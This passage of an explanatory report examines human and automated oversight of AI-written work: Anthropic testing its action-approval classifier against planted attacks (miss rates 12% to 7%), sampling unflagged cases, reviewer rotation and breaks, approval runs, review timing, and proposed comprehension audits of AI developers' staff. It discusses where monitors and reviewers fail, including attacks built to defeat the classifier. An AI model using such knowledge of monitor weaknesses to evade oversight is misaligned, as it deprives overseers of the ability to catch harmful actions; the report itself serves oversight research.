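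The filter then needs testing as much as the human reviewers did. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen its classifier. The share of all attacks that the classifier missed, including a set Anthropic never saw, fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were designed to defeat the classifier, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

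People can also review some of the cases that the filter doesn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the US food assistance program. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions met their error target if the AI flagged all detectable errors, and 17 did if it flagged 60% of them. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews, those numbers were 27 and 25. The simulation assumed that staff corrected a fixed 80% of flagged errors, so it did not account for any decline in their attention.

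Random checks work less well when faults are rare. In the permission example, the filter approved 960 actions, two of them harmful. A random sample of 100 would contain 0.2 harmful actions on average, so planted errors would expose the filter's weaknesses faster.

### Rotation, runs of approvals and review time

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that no one handles too large a share of AI-written code, but they did not test this. If habituation grows with each repetition, fewer repetitions per person should slow it. Rotation would reduce overload only if it also added reviewers. A newcomer also knows less about the program, and experience can improve review, as Google DeepMind's raters became more accurate with practice.

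Breaks have had more testing, at least over short periods. CASRA (2018), a Swiss center for security research, reports that breaks generally improve speed and accuracy in attention tasks. But in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, screeners who worked for an hour without a break did as well as those who rested for ten minutes after every 20, though the breaks made the work less distressing.

Yu and colleagues also suggest that a second person check long runs of approvals. A long run is more suspicious when faults are common. If one output in 1,000 is faulty, a perfect reviewer has a 61% chance of approving any 500 in a row, so most such runs would not be a sign of careless review. On GitHub, where reviewers approved well under half of agents' code, even 20 approvals in a row would be unusual. A reviewer who knew about the rule could also break a run by objecting to something trivial.

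Review time has similar problems. The English mammogram readers sped up by a quarter without a measurable loss of detection, and a reviewer who leaves a page open during lunch can appear thorough without having read it carefully. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people take longer over more complex outputs, which is harder to explain away than a change in average speed. They also warn that employers could use such data for surveillance, and that people may start working to satisfy the measure. Unusually quick decisions or long runs of approvals could still help an employer choose which decisions to recheck.

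### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether staff at AI developers understand the work they have approved. Independent auditors would choose and study a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and then question the people responsible in a kind of oral examination, held at short notice. Staff could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.

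They would need to thoroughly understand the design, the code's behavior and the process they followed. They would not have to explain what researchers in general do not yet understand, such as why a model behaves as it does. If the team failed, the company would have to pause release of any system that depended on the work until the team corrected the problem. Repeated failures would bring wider restrictions.

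A person who does not understand the code cannot judge it, even with more time or fewer prompts, and the audits address this weakness. But they test the team's combined knowledge, so a team can pass if at least one person can answer each important question, even if the colleague who approved the code never read it. The audits also do not measure the catch rate, because people who understand a design well can still overlook a fault in it.

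Partly because of the accountability experiment, Bodkin and colleagues expect staff to take more care to understand their work if they might be audited. They also want to keep audit results out of performance reviews, which should encourage honest answers but leaves individuals with less to lose than in an ordinary examination.

No developer appears to have tried such audits. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if staff would fail on 25% of all work, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the failure rate were 5%, it would take 90 audits. Tracking a decline is harder, because with 17 audits every three months, a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 25% would increase the expected number of failures from about two to about four, which could easily be due to chance.
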